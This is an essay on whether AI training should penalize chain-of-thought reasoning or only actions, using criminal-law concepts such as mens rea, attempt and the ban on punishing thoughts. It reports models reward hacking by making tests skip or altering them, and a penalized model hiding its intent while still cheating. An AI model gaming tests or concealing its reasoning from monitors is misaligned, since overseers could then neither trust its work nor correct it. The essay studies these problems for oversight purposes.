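# Should AI oversight penalize reasoning or only actions?

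## What is the choice between penalizing reasoning and penalizing actions?

Many AI systems now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act, and their developers can read it. Sometimes a system writes plainly that it is about to cheat. To try to catch the problem early, the developer can lower the system's reward in training for writing such a statement. The alternative is to leave the text alone and lower the reward only when the system actually cheats. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that a model penalized for writing such statements kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

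Criminal law has dealt with a similar problem for centuries, and people who argue about AI often borrow its terms. In doing so, they tend to conflate two questions that may need different answers: what to penalize in a model during training, and what to hold a company liable for after its model has done harm.

### How training shapes the reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software draws one according to those probabilities. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write at length before answering. If it can also use tools, it is an agent, and it alternates between this written reasoning and actions such as opening or editing a file.

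A model does some of its computation through its reasoning text, which Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* as a form of working memory. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it emits a token, so any long enough series of steps has to pass through the text. They add that the text is still an incomplete record of the computation.

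Developers teach this habit mostly through reinforcement learning, which means letting the model try, scoring the result and adjusting the network. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published its procedure in detail. For each question the model made 16 attempts. In the first version, R1-Zero, simple rules scored each attempt on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning and the answer sat between the proper markers. The training software then turned each score into an "advantage":

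advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The software adjusts the network to make the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely in similar situations, and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives the general formula, which multiplies the advantage by the direction of change that would make each token more probable. The probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the whole attempt, including the reasoning, becomes more or less likely. DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero, whose average accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

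The update is crude, though. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) points out that DeepSeek's method gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it cannot encourage one part of the reasoning and discourage another. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed DeepSeek's work for publication, made the same complaint in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, saying that a correct answer brings a reward for everything before it, including dead ends. A developer who never grades the reasoning therefore still changes it, because training makes whatever the model wrote on the way to a rewarded result more likely.

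### Monitors, and three kinds of penalty

A monitor is an AI model that reads what another model does and flags misbehavior. OpenAI prompted GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, to monitor a stronger reasoning model during training. The stronger model received partly finished software and an instruction to pass all the unit tests, which are small programs that check whether other code works. It sometimes found a shortcut. In one case, it proposed in its reasoning a function that would make the testing tool skip every test, and then added that function. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not want.

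The monitor caught far more of these hacks when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions. This is unsurprising, because a statement like "Let's hack" in the reasoning is much easier to find than a flaw planted in thousands of lines of code. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a later and broader test, found the same advantage in almost all of its 24 task environments. The paper defined monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior.

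Overseers can use a monitor without penalizing anything. Korbak and colleagues list options such as blocking the flagged action, replacing it with a safer one, or reviewing the case in more depth. During OpenAI's training run, the model discovered two hacks that worked in nearly every environment, and each time staff noticed and repaired the flaw that made the hack possible. They did not have to lower the model's reward because of the content of its reasoning. Overseers can therefore read a great deal of a model's reasoning even if they firmly refuse to penalize it.

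For those who do want to penalize, there are three policies to compare.

- A **reasoning penalty** depends on what the chain of thought says. In OpenAI's experiment, the model received a lower reward whenever its reasoning triggered the monitor.
- An **action-only penalty** depends on outputs, tool use and results. The grader never sees the reasoning.
- An **intent-graded penalty** needs a bad act, but its size varies with the state of mind behind the act, so far as the reasoning reveals it.

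Real training runs mix the two approaches. When DeepSeek trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, its helpfulness grader scored only the final summary, while its harmlessness grader scored the entire response, including the reasoning. The reward also included a style measure, the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language.

How much the choice matters depends on how informative models' reasoning remains, and the outlook for that has worsened. In December 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale it was then using did not materially reduce monitorability. Its newer study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), examined how much models can do without written reasoning and how much they can control what their reasoning contains. OpenAI concluded from these measures, which it acknowledges are imperfect proxies,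 that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers were already saying something similar about Astra, an OpenAI model.

### Four attempts at one task

Take OpenAI's task in its simplest form. An agent must make failing software tests pass, and the developer wants it to do so by fixing the code. Consider four attempts:

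- **A.** The agent considers altering the tests, rejects the idea and fixes the code.
- **B.** It plans to alter the tests and does so.
- **C.** It alters the tests in the mistaken belief that this is allowed.
- **D.** It plans to alter the tests, but the file is locked.

"Plans" and "belief" here refer to the contents of the chain of thought. The terms don't imply that a model has plans or beliefs in a fuller sense, or that the text reports them accurately. The table covers the case where the text is accurate and the grader notices every altered test.

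| Attempt | Reasoning penalty | Action-only penalty | Intent-graded penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Considers it, fixes the code | No, unless the monitor flags any mention of altering tests | No | No |
| B. Plans it and does it | Yes | Yes | Yes, in full |
| C. Does it, thinking it is allowed | No, if the monitor looks for intent to cheat | Yes, as much as B | Yes, but less than B |
| D. Plans it, file is locked | Yes | No, unless a failed edit counts as an action | No, unless a failed edit counts as a bad act |

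To calculate how these verdicts affect the model, suppose that the four attempts form one group and that in D the agent gives up on the locked file and repairs the code instead. Every attempt that ends with passing tests earns a reward of 1 before any penalty. A full penalty removes the whole reward, and a reduced penalty removes half.

Under the action-only penalty, A and D have an advantage of +1, and B and C have −1, so training reinforces the plan to cheat in D as strongly as the honest reasoning in A. Under a reasoning penalty aimed at intent to cheat, A and C have +1, and B and D have −1. Training then reinforces C, where the agent altered the tests by mistake, because the penalty doesn't depend on the action. If a monitor instead flagged every mention of altering tests, all four attempts would earn 0, and the model would learn nothing from the group. Under the intent-graded penalty,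 A and D have about +0.9, C has −0.3 and B has −1.5.

The gap between B and C in the last set of numbers is a concern, since the two attempts contain the same act and differ only in the text before it. An intent-graded penalty therefore still puts some pressure on the reasoning, because a model that alters tests loses less if its reasoning reads like an honest misunderstanding. This pressure is narrower than that of a reasoning penalty, as it applies only when there has been a bad act.

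*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (Azarbal and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to worry about attempt A, innocent as it may look. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems that each included one incorrect test, along with a prompt urging it to pass the tests even by special-casing its solution. They kept only the honest solutions, removed that prompt, and trained the model on them. The model then hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind, although every answer in its training data was honest. Some of the reasoning in that data closely matched attempt A. In one passage, the model noted that the code could work around the incorrect test, then chose to write the correct logic. The experiment used direct imitation of selected answers, not reinforcement learning, and the researchers doubt that this mechanism explains hacking in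 leading models. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that a developer only needs to reward honest results.

### The legal terms

The four attempts differ in two ways that criminal lawyers also distinguish. *Actus reus*, the guilty act, is the conduct that the law forbids. In the example, that conduct is altering the tests, which the agent does in B and C but not in A. Whether it does so in D depends on how far it got.

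Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, called *mens rea*, together with the act, though there are exceptions. *Mens ReAI?*, an essay on AI and the courts, describes the American case of Ryan Holle, who was found guilty of murder because friends had taken his car to a burglary and one of them killed someone there. Holle was somewhere else at the time.

Under intent-based liability, the legal result depends on what the actor meant or knew. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, observe that this is true in copyright and free speech law as well as criminal law. The mental state required for guilt varies by offense, which matters for attempt C. According to the law and policy site Just Security, most ordinary American criminal statutes require only that the defendant knew the relevant facts, not that he knew he was breaking the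 law. An agent that knew it was altering tests, and was wrong only about the rules, would meet that requirement for guilt, so a developer who treated C leniently would be more lenient than much of the criminal law.

Strict liability ignores both a person's state of mind and how careful they were. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* uses the example of a farmer who must pay for the damage his animals do, whatever he intended. An action-only penalty resembles strict liability in that it treats B and C the same.

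Ayres and Balkin would apply objective standards to AI because they think that current AI agents lack human-like intentions and that a test of intention might let the people who use them escape liability. Their argument is about who should be held responsible for harm, not what reward a developer should assign to attempt C. A company could be strictly liable for every altered test while using any of the three penalties in training.

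### How a training penalty differs from punishment

OpenAI used the legal comparison in a December 2025 study, which says that training teaches a reasoning model to treat its chain of thought as a private space, as a person can think privately without being punished for "thought crimes." The comparison is helpful but limited, because a training penalty and a criminal sentence work very differently.

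A criminal penalty deters some people because they know about it and fear it. A training penalty requires neither threat nor understanding. The software scores an attempt and changes the network, which then produces the next attempt. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent." On his account, rewarding a machine for putting trash in a bin strengthens the computations that led it to do so, such as recognizing trash, but need not make it desire reward. He limits this argument to a family of methods that includes DeepSeek's. One reader replied that training does search for behavior that earns a lot of reward, and the dispute remains unresolved. Korbak and colleagues also warn that a model might become aware that someone is monitoring its reasoning. If it adjusted its conduct as a result, it would be responding to something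 closer to a threat.

Arguments about deterring crime therefore apply partly to training. The chance of detection matters in both, but probably more in training. A thief who isn't caught keeps the proceeds, but when a grader misses an altered test, the tests pass and the model earns a full reward, so the update makes the same cheat more likely.

Penalizing reasoning can make a model write less of what it was penalized for writing, including the useful remark in attempt A that the tests could be altered and shouldn't be. The overseer then loses that information. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2024) argues that rules about mens rea protect human liberty and keep people from being scared out of public discussion, and that neither concern applies to AI programs, which have no such liberty and "cannot be chilled." That seems right about fear, but a penalty can reduce what a model writes without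 frightening it.

Arguments about what someone deserves are harder to carry over from law to AI training. A judge may give a lighter sentence for an honest mistake because the defendant deserves less blame. A developer who wanted to treat attempt C leniently for the same reason would first have to show that a model can deserve blame at all, and Ayres and Balkin's view of current systems suggests that it can't. There may instead be a practical reason for leniency, because the update in C lowers the probability of everything in the attempt, including the agent's effort to work out what its instructions allowed. If those instructions were ambiguous, it would be easier to rewrite them.

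## Why does the law refuse to punish thoughts alone?

Overseers who penalize reasoning can end up penalizing a model that has only written down a plan. Criminal law has an old rule against punishing people this way, Justinian's maxim *cogitationis poenam nemo patitur*, or "no one may be punished merely for thinking." In *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018), the legal philosopher Gabriel Mendlow takes "thoughts" to include beliefs, desires, fantasies and intentions that a person hasn't acted on. He observes that hardly anyone disputes the rule, but that its justification is "something of a mystery."

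One common defense of the rule against punishing thoughts is that life would be unbearable without it. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen wrote that if the state punished every improper thought, "all mankind would be criminals." Mendlow answers that life would also be unbearable if the state punished every improper act, including petty betrayals, yet nobody concludes that it should punish no acts. Legislators could punish only the few thoughts that are dangerous, wicked and provable, if there are any.

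### Harmless, innocent and unprovable

Most lawyers would say that no crime consists of thought alone, because thoughts are harmless, innocent or impossible to prove. Mendlow tests these reasons against the case of someone who firmly intends to kill.

On harm, Mendlow borrows a distinction from R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law. Some thinking, such as fantasizing or contemplating, is complete in itself, while an intention is incomplete until the person acts on it. Someone who intends to kill is committed to looking for an opportunity and taking it. People also tend to stick with their decisions, partly because they give too much weight to evidence that supports those decisions. He concludes that a competent person's intention to kill can be as dangerous as reckless driving or keeping volatile explosives, which are both crimes.

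The argument from innocence has more defenders. The criminal law theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue that a person who merely intends a crime isn't yet culpable, because she can still remove the risk by changing her mind. Mendlow replies that someone who has stolen nuclear launch codes but not yet used them also has full control over the risk, and the public may still condemn her. He adds that if an unexecuted intention to kill wronged nobody, the intended victim would have no standing to resent it or demand an apology. The philosopher George Sher would accept something like that result. As Director describes it, Sher's thesis is that no purely private thought is morally wrong, although it can reflect badly on the thinker's character. Mendlow's appeal to ordinary resentment doesn't settle this moral disagreement.

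The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that no earthly court can "fathom the intentions of the mind" except through outward actions. Mendlow points out that courts already come close to doing so. The federal carjacking statute requires an intent to kill or seriously harm, and the Supreme Court held that a conditional intent is enough. In that case, the only evidence of the intent seems to have been an accomplice's testimony that the defendant would have used his gun if a driver had given him a "hard time." A confession or a diary entry could also prove such an intent.

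Mendlow wants to explain why punishing a thought would wrong the thinker even if the court had all the facts right. He grants that bare intentions are difficult to prove and that trying to prove them would encourage intrusive policing. These are good reasons for a state not to try, but he thinks they don't explain what is wrong with punishing thought. Similarly, torture tends to produce unreliable information, but that isn't why it wrongs the victim.

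### Mendlow's argument and the replies to it

His explanation is that punishing thought is an indirect form of mind control. In outline, the argument runs:

1. If the state may never, even in principle, forcibly stop a type of wrongdoing simply because it is wrong, the state may not punish it either.
2. The state may never forcibly stop a person's thoughts simply because they are wrong.
3. Therefore, the state may not punish thoughts.

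Mendlow calls the principle behind the first premise the Enforceability Constraint. Police may take illegally sold cigarettes out of the seller's hand or remove a bomb-maker from his laboratory. Mendlow claims that the state may in principle use force to stop any recognized crime, even if the force needed in a particular case would be excessive. If police could stop a chemist from making methamphetamine in a treehouse only by felling the tree and paralyzing him, they must leave the tree standing, but the state may still punish him. The moral idea is that if stopping you from doing something would violate your right to do it, then imposing terrible consequences on you for doing it, on the same ground, would violate that right too.

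The second premise relies on a right to mental integrity, meaning freedom from direct and forcible manipulation of one's mind. Mendlow imagines a device that could find and remove a criminal intention without doing any other damage, and he thinks using it would still be wrong. He finds the right in American case law. In *Stanley v. Georgia*, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on possessing obscene material in private and rejected any government power "to control men's minds." The right has limits, since the Court has also let a state force antipsychotic drugs on a dangerous prisoner when the treatment was in his medical interest. Mendlow can accept this because the intrusion was justified by the danger the prisoner posed, whereas punishment depends on wrongfulness.

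The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez attacked the first premise. According to CrimProf Blog's *Brennan-Marquez on The Power to Punish* (2019), he argues that Mendlow has the relation backwards, because a power to control an activity implies a power to punish it, but not the reverse. If Mendlow were right, the state could in principle directly control anything it may punish. Brennan-Marquez's counterexample is being under the influence of drugs, which he says the state may punish but may never forcibly interrupt. In *May the State Punish What It May Not Prevent?* (2020), Mendlow called the counterexample dubious, denied that his principle encourages police violence, and complained that Brennan-Marquez had not answered the moral argument for the premise. Brennan-Marquez is right about what the premise implies, but the implication is less alarming if, as Mendlow insists, limits on reasonable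 force still bind the police.

Frederick Schauer (2021) raises a more basic objection in *Freedom of Thought?*. He doubts that highly effective persuasion is profoundly different from imposing a sanction for a thought. If Schauer is right, Mendlow needs to explain why punishment is unlike every other way of influencing people, and he hasn't. The second premise is also less secure in law than Mendlow suggests. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights explicitly mentions mental integrity, but Douglas and Forsberg (2021) present a legal right to it as one that states have yet to recognize in the way many recognize a right to bodily integrity. Mendlow says he hasn't fully justified either premise. To explain why law enforcement may override a person's right over her body but not her mind, he offers only a suspicion that our mental states, more than our actions, make us who we are.

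Duff defends the maxim on other grounds, arguing that respecting people as responsible agents means leaving them a *locus poenitentiae*, a chance to change their minds, until they have begun to commit the crime. Mendlow objects that this assumes an intention can't already be a punishable wrong, and that it is naïve to give the benefit of the doubt to someone who clearly won't reconsider. Even so, Duff's argument is useful for AI training.

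### How little conduct is enough

In practice, the maxim protects only thoughts that a person hasn't begun to act on, and a fairly small act can remove the protection. Under the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have drawn on, a person commits an attempt if she has the state of mind that the full crime requires and purposely takes a "substantial step" in a course of conduct meant to end in the crime (*Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, Open Casebook). The step must also be "strongly corroborative" of the criminal purpose. According to a treatise chapter, *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, the drafters wanted to widen liability for attempts because they considered a person who takes such a step dangerous enough to justify intervention, even if she is still far from finishing.

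An act can satisfy the definition and still look innocent. The British scholar Glanville Williams described a man who walks up to a haystack, fills his pipe and lights a match. Nobody watching can tell whether he wants to smoke or to burn the hay. A believable confession would remove the doubt, but most of the evidence of his guilt would then be his own words.

Conspiracy goes further, because the core of the crime is an agreement, which people can make with words alone. Many conspiracy statutes also require an overt act by one of the conspirators. *United States v. Valle* concerned a New York police officer who wrote to other users of a fetish website about violence against women he knew, and sent them the women's photographs. His profile stated that everything he wrote was fantasy. A jury convicted him of conspiring to kidnap, but the trial judge acquitted him, and an appeals court upheld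 the acquittal. The case was difficult because fantasy and a real agreement can look identical in writing. Judge Parker (2015) wrote that the appeals court was "loath to give the government the power to punish us for our thoughts." Federal drug law, as quoted in CALI's *Chapter Eight*, sets the same penalties for conspiracy and attempt as for the completed offense.

Critics say that hate-crime and terrorism laws punish thought while claiming to punish conduct. Colb (2009), in *Are "Hate Crimes" the Same Thing as "Thought Crimes"?*, reported that some Republicans made this complaint when Congress extended the federal hate-crime law. Terrorism laws draw the same complaint because they can apply to acts that are harmless in themselves. The federal bans on material support for terrorism cover any service or property, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Material Support*,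 and carry up to 15 or 20 years in prison.

The old maxim doesn't help these critics, since the defendants have all done something. But Mendlow (2020), in *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes*, thinks they have noticed a real problem, which also affects ordinary attempts. Suppose someone tries to kill an enemy by sticking pins in a doll. The conduct is harmless, so a long sentence would seem to punish the intention. Williams accepted this and treated the act in an attempt merely as evidence of a firm intention. Mendlow proposes a stricter rule, the "action-as-object requirement", under which the state may punish only the action, never the mental state as a separate wrong. A judge could still lengthen a sentence because of a motive, but only if the motive made the action itself worse or more blameworthy.

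It is unclear how much the stricter rule would change. A supporter of hate-crime laws can argue that beating a man because of his race is a worse action than beating him over a debt, so the longer sentence punishes the action. An intent-graded penalty treats deliberately altering the tests (attempt B) more severely than altering them by mistake (attempt C), and it is similarly unclear whether the extra severity is for the action or the intent.

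### The three reasons applied to a chain of thought

The argument from proof is much weaker for a reasoning model than for a person, because a developer can read the model's chain of thought at any time, while Blackstone's court couldn't see into the defendant's mind. Even for people, the argument may depend on the state of technology. In 2012, the neuroscientist Jack Gallant told the legal scholar Adam Kolber that brain imaging would reveal people's verbal thoughts "within a few years."

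Part of the argument still holds, because a model's written reasoning can mislead a reader about what produced its behavior. Mendlow notes that we believe a friend's stated intentions only because we have some evidence that she is trustworthy, usually that she has kept her word in the past. A developer can check a model the same way, on a far larger scale, by comparing thousands of its written plans with what it then did.

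A written plan to alter the tests can make a model more likely to alter them, because each token the model generates depends on the text before it. But under Duff's distinction between contemplating and intending, the agent only contemplates altering the tests in attempt A, where it decides against doing so, and intends to alter them in attempts B and D.

Penalizing attempt A still looks wrong, for a reason that has little to do with blame. A model has to consider a shortcut before it can deliberately reject it, and penalizing the whole attempt would make both the idea and the rejection less likely. In the experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, a model trained only on honest solutions came to cheat more, which suggests that reinforcing reasoning like A's may not be entirely safe. But a penalty wouldn't necessarily help, because a method like DeepSeek's can't remove the temptation while keeping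 the refusal.

Duff's point about the chance to change one's mind has a practical equivalent in AI training. An agent might decide to alter the tests, then change its mind a few lines later and fix the code. If the monitor penalizes any statement of intent to cheat, the agent gets a reward of 0 whether or not it turns back, so training does not favor turning back. Under an action-only penalty, it gets 1 if it turns back and 0 if it goes ahead. This is a good reason not to penalize unexecuted plans, whether or not a model has any autonomy to respect.

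Mendlow's own argument is the hardest to apply to AI because it assumes a being with a right over its own mind, and he suspects that this right comes from personhood. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends penalties for AI agents, uses "want" only to describe their goal-directed behavior. Such behavior may be enough for a penalty to work, but it falls far short of establishing a claim to mental integrity.

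If an AI system had a right to mental integrity, that right would count against most training, not only against penalties on reasoning. Mendlow suggests that compulsory education may respect a child's mental integrity because it engages her reason, while brainwashing bypasses it. A training update changes the network directly, so it looks more like brainwashing, even when the grader saw only the model's actions. The right therefore gives a developer little reason to prefer one kind of penalty to the other.

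### When a written plan becomes an act

All of this assumes that a chain of thought is a kind of thought. But it is also text, and text can be part of carrying out a plan. Mendlow distinguishes expressive evidence of an intention, such as a confession or a burglar's diary entry, from executory evidence, the things a person does to carry the intention out, such as having false keys made.

A chain of thought can contain both. The words "Let's hack" resemble the diary entry, but working code for skipping the tests, which the agent only has to copy into a file, is closer to the false keys. The law doesn't count a person's silent planning as conduct, even though it is a step toward the act, so the chain of thought's role as the model's working memory isn't enough to make all planning in it conduct.

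It seems better to count text as an action once it leaves the reasoning. A draft that stays there can't alter a file, and an overseer who reads it in time can still block the edit. The agent has acted once it puts the text into a command or a file, or saves it as notes to reread in a later session. Sending the plan to a second agent would also count, much as words become the guilty act in a conspiracy when they form an agreement. A grader that judges only actions could see all of these.

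This helps with attempt D, in which the agent plans to alter the tests but the file is locked. The answer depends on what the agent did about the lock:

- If it saw in a file listing that the tests were locked and never tried to edit them, it took no substantial step. There is only a plan.
- If it looked up the file's permissions, the step is ambiguous, like lighting a match beside a haystack. Agents check permissions for many honest reasons, so the action by itself doesn't strongly corroborate a plan to cheat. An overseer would need the reasoning to interpret it.
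- If it sent a command to edit the tests and the system refused, that is an attempt. The Code covers people who do everything they believe necessary to bring about the result and fail. Trying to remove the lock would be a substantial step as well.

Repairing the code honestly after a failed edit does not excuse the agent's attempt. The Model Penal Code gives a defense to people who abandon an attempt voluntarily, but not to those who give up because the crime was harder than they expected.

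The Code's premise about danger applies well to models, since a model that tries to edit a locked file will probably edit an unlocked one. If the grader treats a failed edit like a successful one, only attempt A keeps its reward of 1. Its advantage becomes about +1.73, and B, C and D each get about −0.58. When the grader ignored failed edits, D had the same advantage as A. The update also makes D's honest repair less likely, but the grader needs only a log of what the agent tried to do and doesn't have to read the plan.

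## Why does the law grade an act by the state of mind behind it?

Once a person has acted, the maxim against punishing thoughts no longer protects him, and his state of mind often determines which crime he has committed. Suppose a roofer throws a load of old slates off a roof and kills someone on the sidewalk. He could be at any of the Model Penal Code's four levels of fault. The wording for the first three follows the Code as quoted in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021).

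| Level | What the Code requires | The roofer | Crime under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is his conscious object | He sees a rival below and aims at him | Murder |
| Knowledge | He is aware that the result is practically certain | He only wants to clear the roof, but sees a man trapped directly below | Murder |
| Recklessness | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | He knows people use the sidewalk and doesn't look | Usually manslaughter |
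| Negligence | He should be aware of such a risk but isn't | It never occurs to him that anyone might be below | Negligent homicide |

Ordinary carelessness falls below all four. The legal scholar Joshua Kleinfeld points out in *Why the Mind Matters in Criminal Law* that the Code requires a "gross deviation" from acceptable conduct for both recklessness and negligence. He imagines a man who runs through an airport to catch a plane, trips into a stranger and kills him. The man would owe damages but would not be a criminal, though he would be one if he had been running blindfolded for fun.

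Whether a defendant acted knowingly or recklessly can decide how long he spends in prison. *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* (Jones, Montague and Yaffe, 2020) describes someone in Colorado who kills without wanting to. If he knew that someone would die, he is guilty of second-degree murder and often faces 16 to 48 years. If he was only aware of a substantial risk of death, he is guilty of manslaughter, which normally carries two to six years, and the judge doesn't have to send him to prison.

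### Intent is not motive

A person's intent is what he is trying to bring about, including the steps he takes to get there. His motive is the reason he wants it. Ashton gives the English case of a man named Smith, who bribed a mayor because he wanted to expose corruption. The court held that Smith intended to corrupt a public official, whatever his motive, because the bribe was his means of exposing corruption.

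An intended result doesn't have to be likely either. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still intends to kill. If the law required the result to be likely, people could attempt unlikely killings with impunity.

By the same reasoning, an agent that alters the tests so its user won't miss a deadline still intends to alter them, even though its motive is helpful. Knowing that motive may help a developer predict what else the agent will do.

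### The hunter and the bomb casings

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the classic American statement of why intent matters in *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Morissette, a scrap collector, went hunting on an Air Force practice range in Michigan and failed to get a deer. To cover the cost of the trip, he loaded three tons of spent bomb casings onto his truck, flattened them with a tractor and sold them for $84. He did this in daylight and told investigators he had thought the rusting heaps were abandoned.

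The trial judge refused to let the jury consider that belief. In his view, the only question about intent was whether Morissette had meant to take the casings, and Morissette admitted that he had. The jury convicted him.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Jackson wrote that crime generally requires "an evil-meaning mind with an evil-doing hand," and compared the principle to a child's protest of "But I didn't mean to." He accepted that some regulatory offenses do not require intent. But theft is an old crime, and Congress had not removed its intent requirement merely by failing to mention it.

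The trial judge's approach would treat attempts B and C the same, since both agents meant to edit the test file. Whether C deserves Morissette's defense depends on what the agent got wrong. If it thought the file was a discarded copy, its mistake is much like his. If it only misread the rules, it made a mistake about the law, which is usually no excuse.

### Arguments for looking at the mind

The oldest argument is about what people deserve. Kleinfeld traces it to Kant, who held that only a good will is good without limitation. On this view, it is a mistake to blame a person whose mind was innocent, just as it is a category mistake to blame a volcano for erupting or a snake for biting. The argument applies to AI only if a model can deserve blame.

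A second argument is that requiring knowledge for guilt gives people fair warning and control, because they can stay out of prison by acting properly on what they know. Morissette had no such protection at his trial. The signs on the range warned of danger, but he had no notice that the government still wanted its scrap. Jackson connected the mental element to the belief that a normal person can choose between good and evil, and someone who doesn't know the relevant facts can't really make that choice.

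This argument also applies to training, for a practical reason. If nothing in the task told the agent in attempt C that the tests were off limits, a penalty can't teach it to tell forbidden edits from permitted ones. The agent may instead learn to avoid editing any tests, even when a user asks it to.

The third argument is about future conduct. Kleinfeld explains it with a surgeon who operates for good reasons and with all due care, but whose patient dies. There is nothing to deter or rehabilitate and no reason to lock her up, because nobody would want her to act differently next time. A surgeon who killed a patient on purpose, by contrast, would be a danger to future patients. In a footnote, Jackson quoted Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked." The difference matters to the dog because a person who kicks it once may well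 do so again.

Kleinfeld prefers a different account, in which punishment repairs shared values that a crime has attacked. Pushing a man over expresses contempt for his rights in a way that tripping into him does not, though the two movements may look the same. Kleinfeld also worries that a theory like this could justify punishing scapegoats, and he values *mens rea* partly because it forces a court to consider the individual defendant. Neither point matters much for a training update, which has no public audience and no defendant. The forward-looking argument carries over best because it doesn't require a view about what anyone deserves.

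### Are the levels of fault real?

That argument works only if the legal categories correspond to real differences between people. The Legal Realists, a school of American legal thought, suspected that the categories often don't. As Jones and colleagues describe their view, a court that calls a defendant "knowing" may only be expressing its wish to punish him more.

Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, looked for a difference by scanning the brains of 40 people as they played a smuggling game. In each round, the player saw one to five suitcases, exactly one of which held valuable contents, and decided whether to carry a randomly picked suitcase through a checkpoint. When there was only one suitcase, players knew they would be carrying the contents, and when there were more, they knew only that there was a 20% to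 50% chance of it. They also saw ten tunnels, some of them guarded, which indicated the chance of a search. Smuggling the contents through earned a hypothetical $2,000, getting caught with them cost $4,000, and players took home 1% of the payout from one random round.

The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort data into categories, on scans from rounds in which the player agreed to carry a suitcase. They then tested whether it could separate knowing from reckless players in data it had not seen:

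| Order of information | Suitcases compared | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Search risk first (20 people) | One and five | 71% |
| Search risk first | One and three | 79.6% |
| Search risk first | One and two | 55.3%, not significantly better than chance |
| Suitcases first (20 people) | One and five | 32.1% |

The last result is odd, because guessing between two options should succeed about half the time. The researchers suggest that players who saw the suitcases first may have been waiting for the rest of the information before working out the risks. A score so far below half may also mean that results from groups of 20 are unstable.

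The researchers list other limits to their study. The players all came from one part of Virginia, knew the exact odds and ran no risk of going to jail. The scanner recorded their brain activity while they decided, whereas a court has to judge a state of mind long afterwards. The same brain pattern might also appear when someone estimates a probability that has nothing to do with crime.

Jones and colleagues, all three of whom worked on the experiment, argue that its results are inconsistent with the idea that the distinction is arbitrary. That goes too far, because the Realists' complaint was about how judges and juries apply the labels, which an experiment without a judge or jury can't test. Other experiments give the Realists some support. Under some conditions, people sorting written scenarios confused knowledge with recklessness about half the time, and even those who sorted well often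 failed to rank the knowing act as worse.

The scanner study better supports the more modest claim that certainty and uncertainty can involve different brain activity. The researchers also take the weak result for one suitcase against two as a sign that the boundary may be a continuum. If so, an overseer grading an AI system's state of mind might do better with a scale of probabilities than with four categories.

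### Defining intent for a machine

Ashton wanted definitions of intent that a programmer could use and a court might accept, so he took them from legal sources. He distinguishes four kinds:

- **Direct intent:** the agent had a choice, foresaw that its action could cause a result, and aimed at that result.
- **Means-end intent:** the result was a necessary step toward something else the agent directly intended.
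- **Oblique intent:** the result was an almost certain side effect. Someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money obliquely intends the passengers' deaths. This is true even if the bomb is unreliable, because they will almost certainly die if it works.
- **Ulterior intent:** the agent has committed itself to a later action if certain conditions arise, and would intend the result at that point.

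An agent that alters the tests to get a passing result directly intends that result, and it intends the altered file as a means. If the edit hides a bug that is almost certain to reach users, the agent also obliquely intends for the bug to reach them. An agent that decides to alter the tests only if its honest repair fails has ulterior intent.

Ashton's definition of direct intent seems too broad in one respect. He allows an overseer to infer that an agent aimed at a result whenever the agent had an alternative that it foresaw was less likely to cause that result. He defends this with the example of someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head, where the inference is plainly right. But a speeding driver who knows he might crash could also have driven more slowly, and he isn't trying to crash. The rule would therefore count a great deal of recklessness as direct intent.

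Other definitions rely on counterfactuals, meaning what the agent would have done if circumstances had been different. Some earlier versions, as Ashton summarizes them, count an outcome as intended if the agent's best plan would change when that outcome became unobtainable. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, instead imagine that the outcome is guaranteed. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother. In simplified form, an agent that chose action *a* over an alternative *b* intended outcome *o* if:

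E[U(*b*)] < E[U(*a*)] ≤ E[U(*b*) with *o* guaranteed]

U is the value the agent places on what happens, and E is the average over everything it thinks might happen. The first inequality means *b* was the worse choice as things stood. The second means *b* would have been at least as good if *o* had been certain to happen anyway. The full definition also covers outcomes that matter only in combination, and it excludes any that played no part in the agent's reasons.

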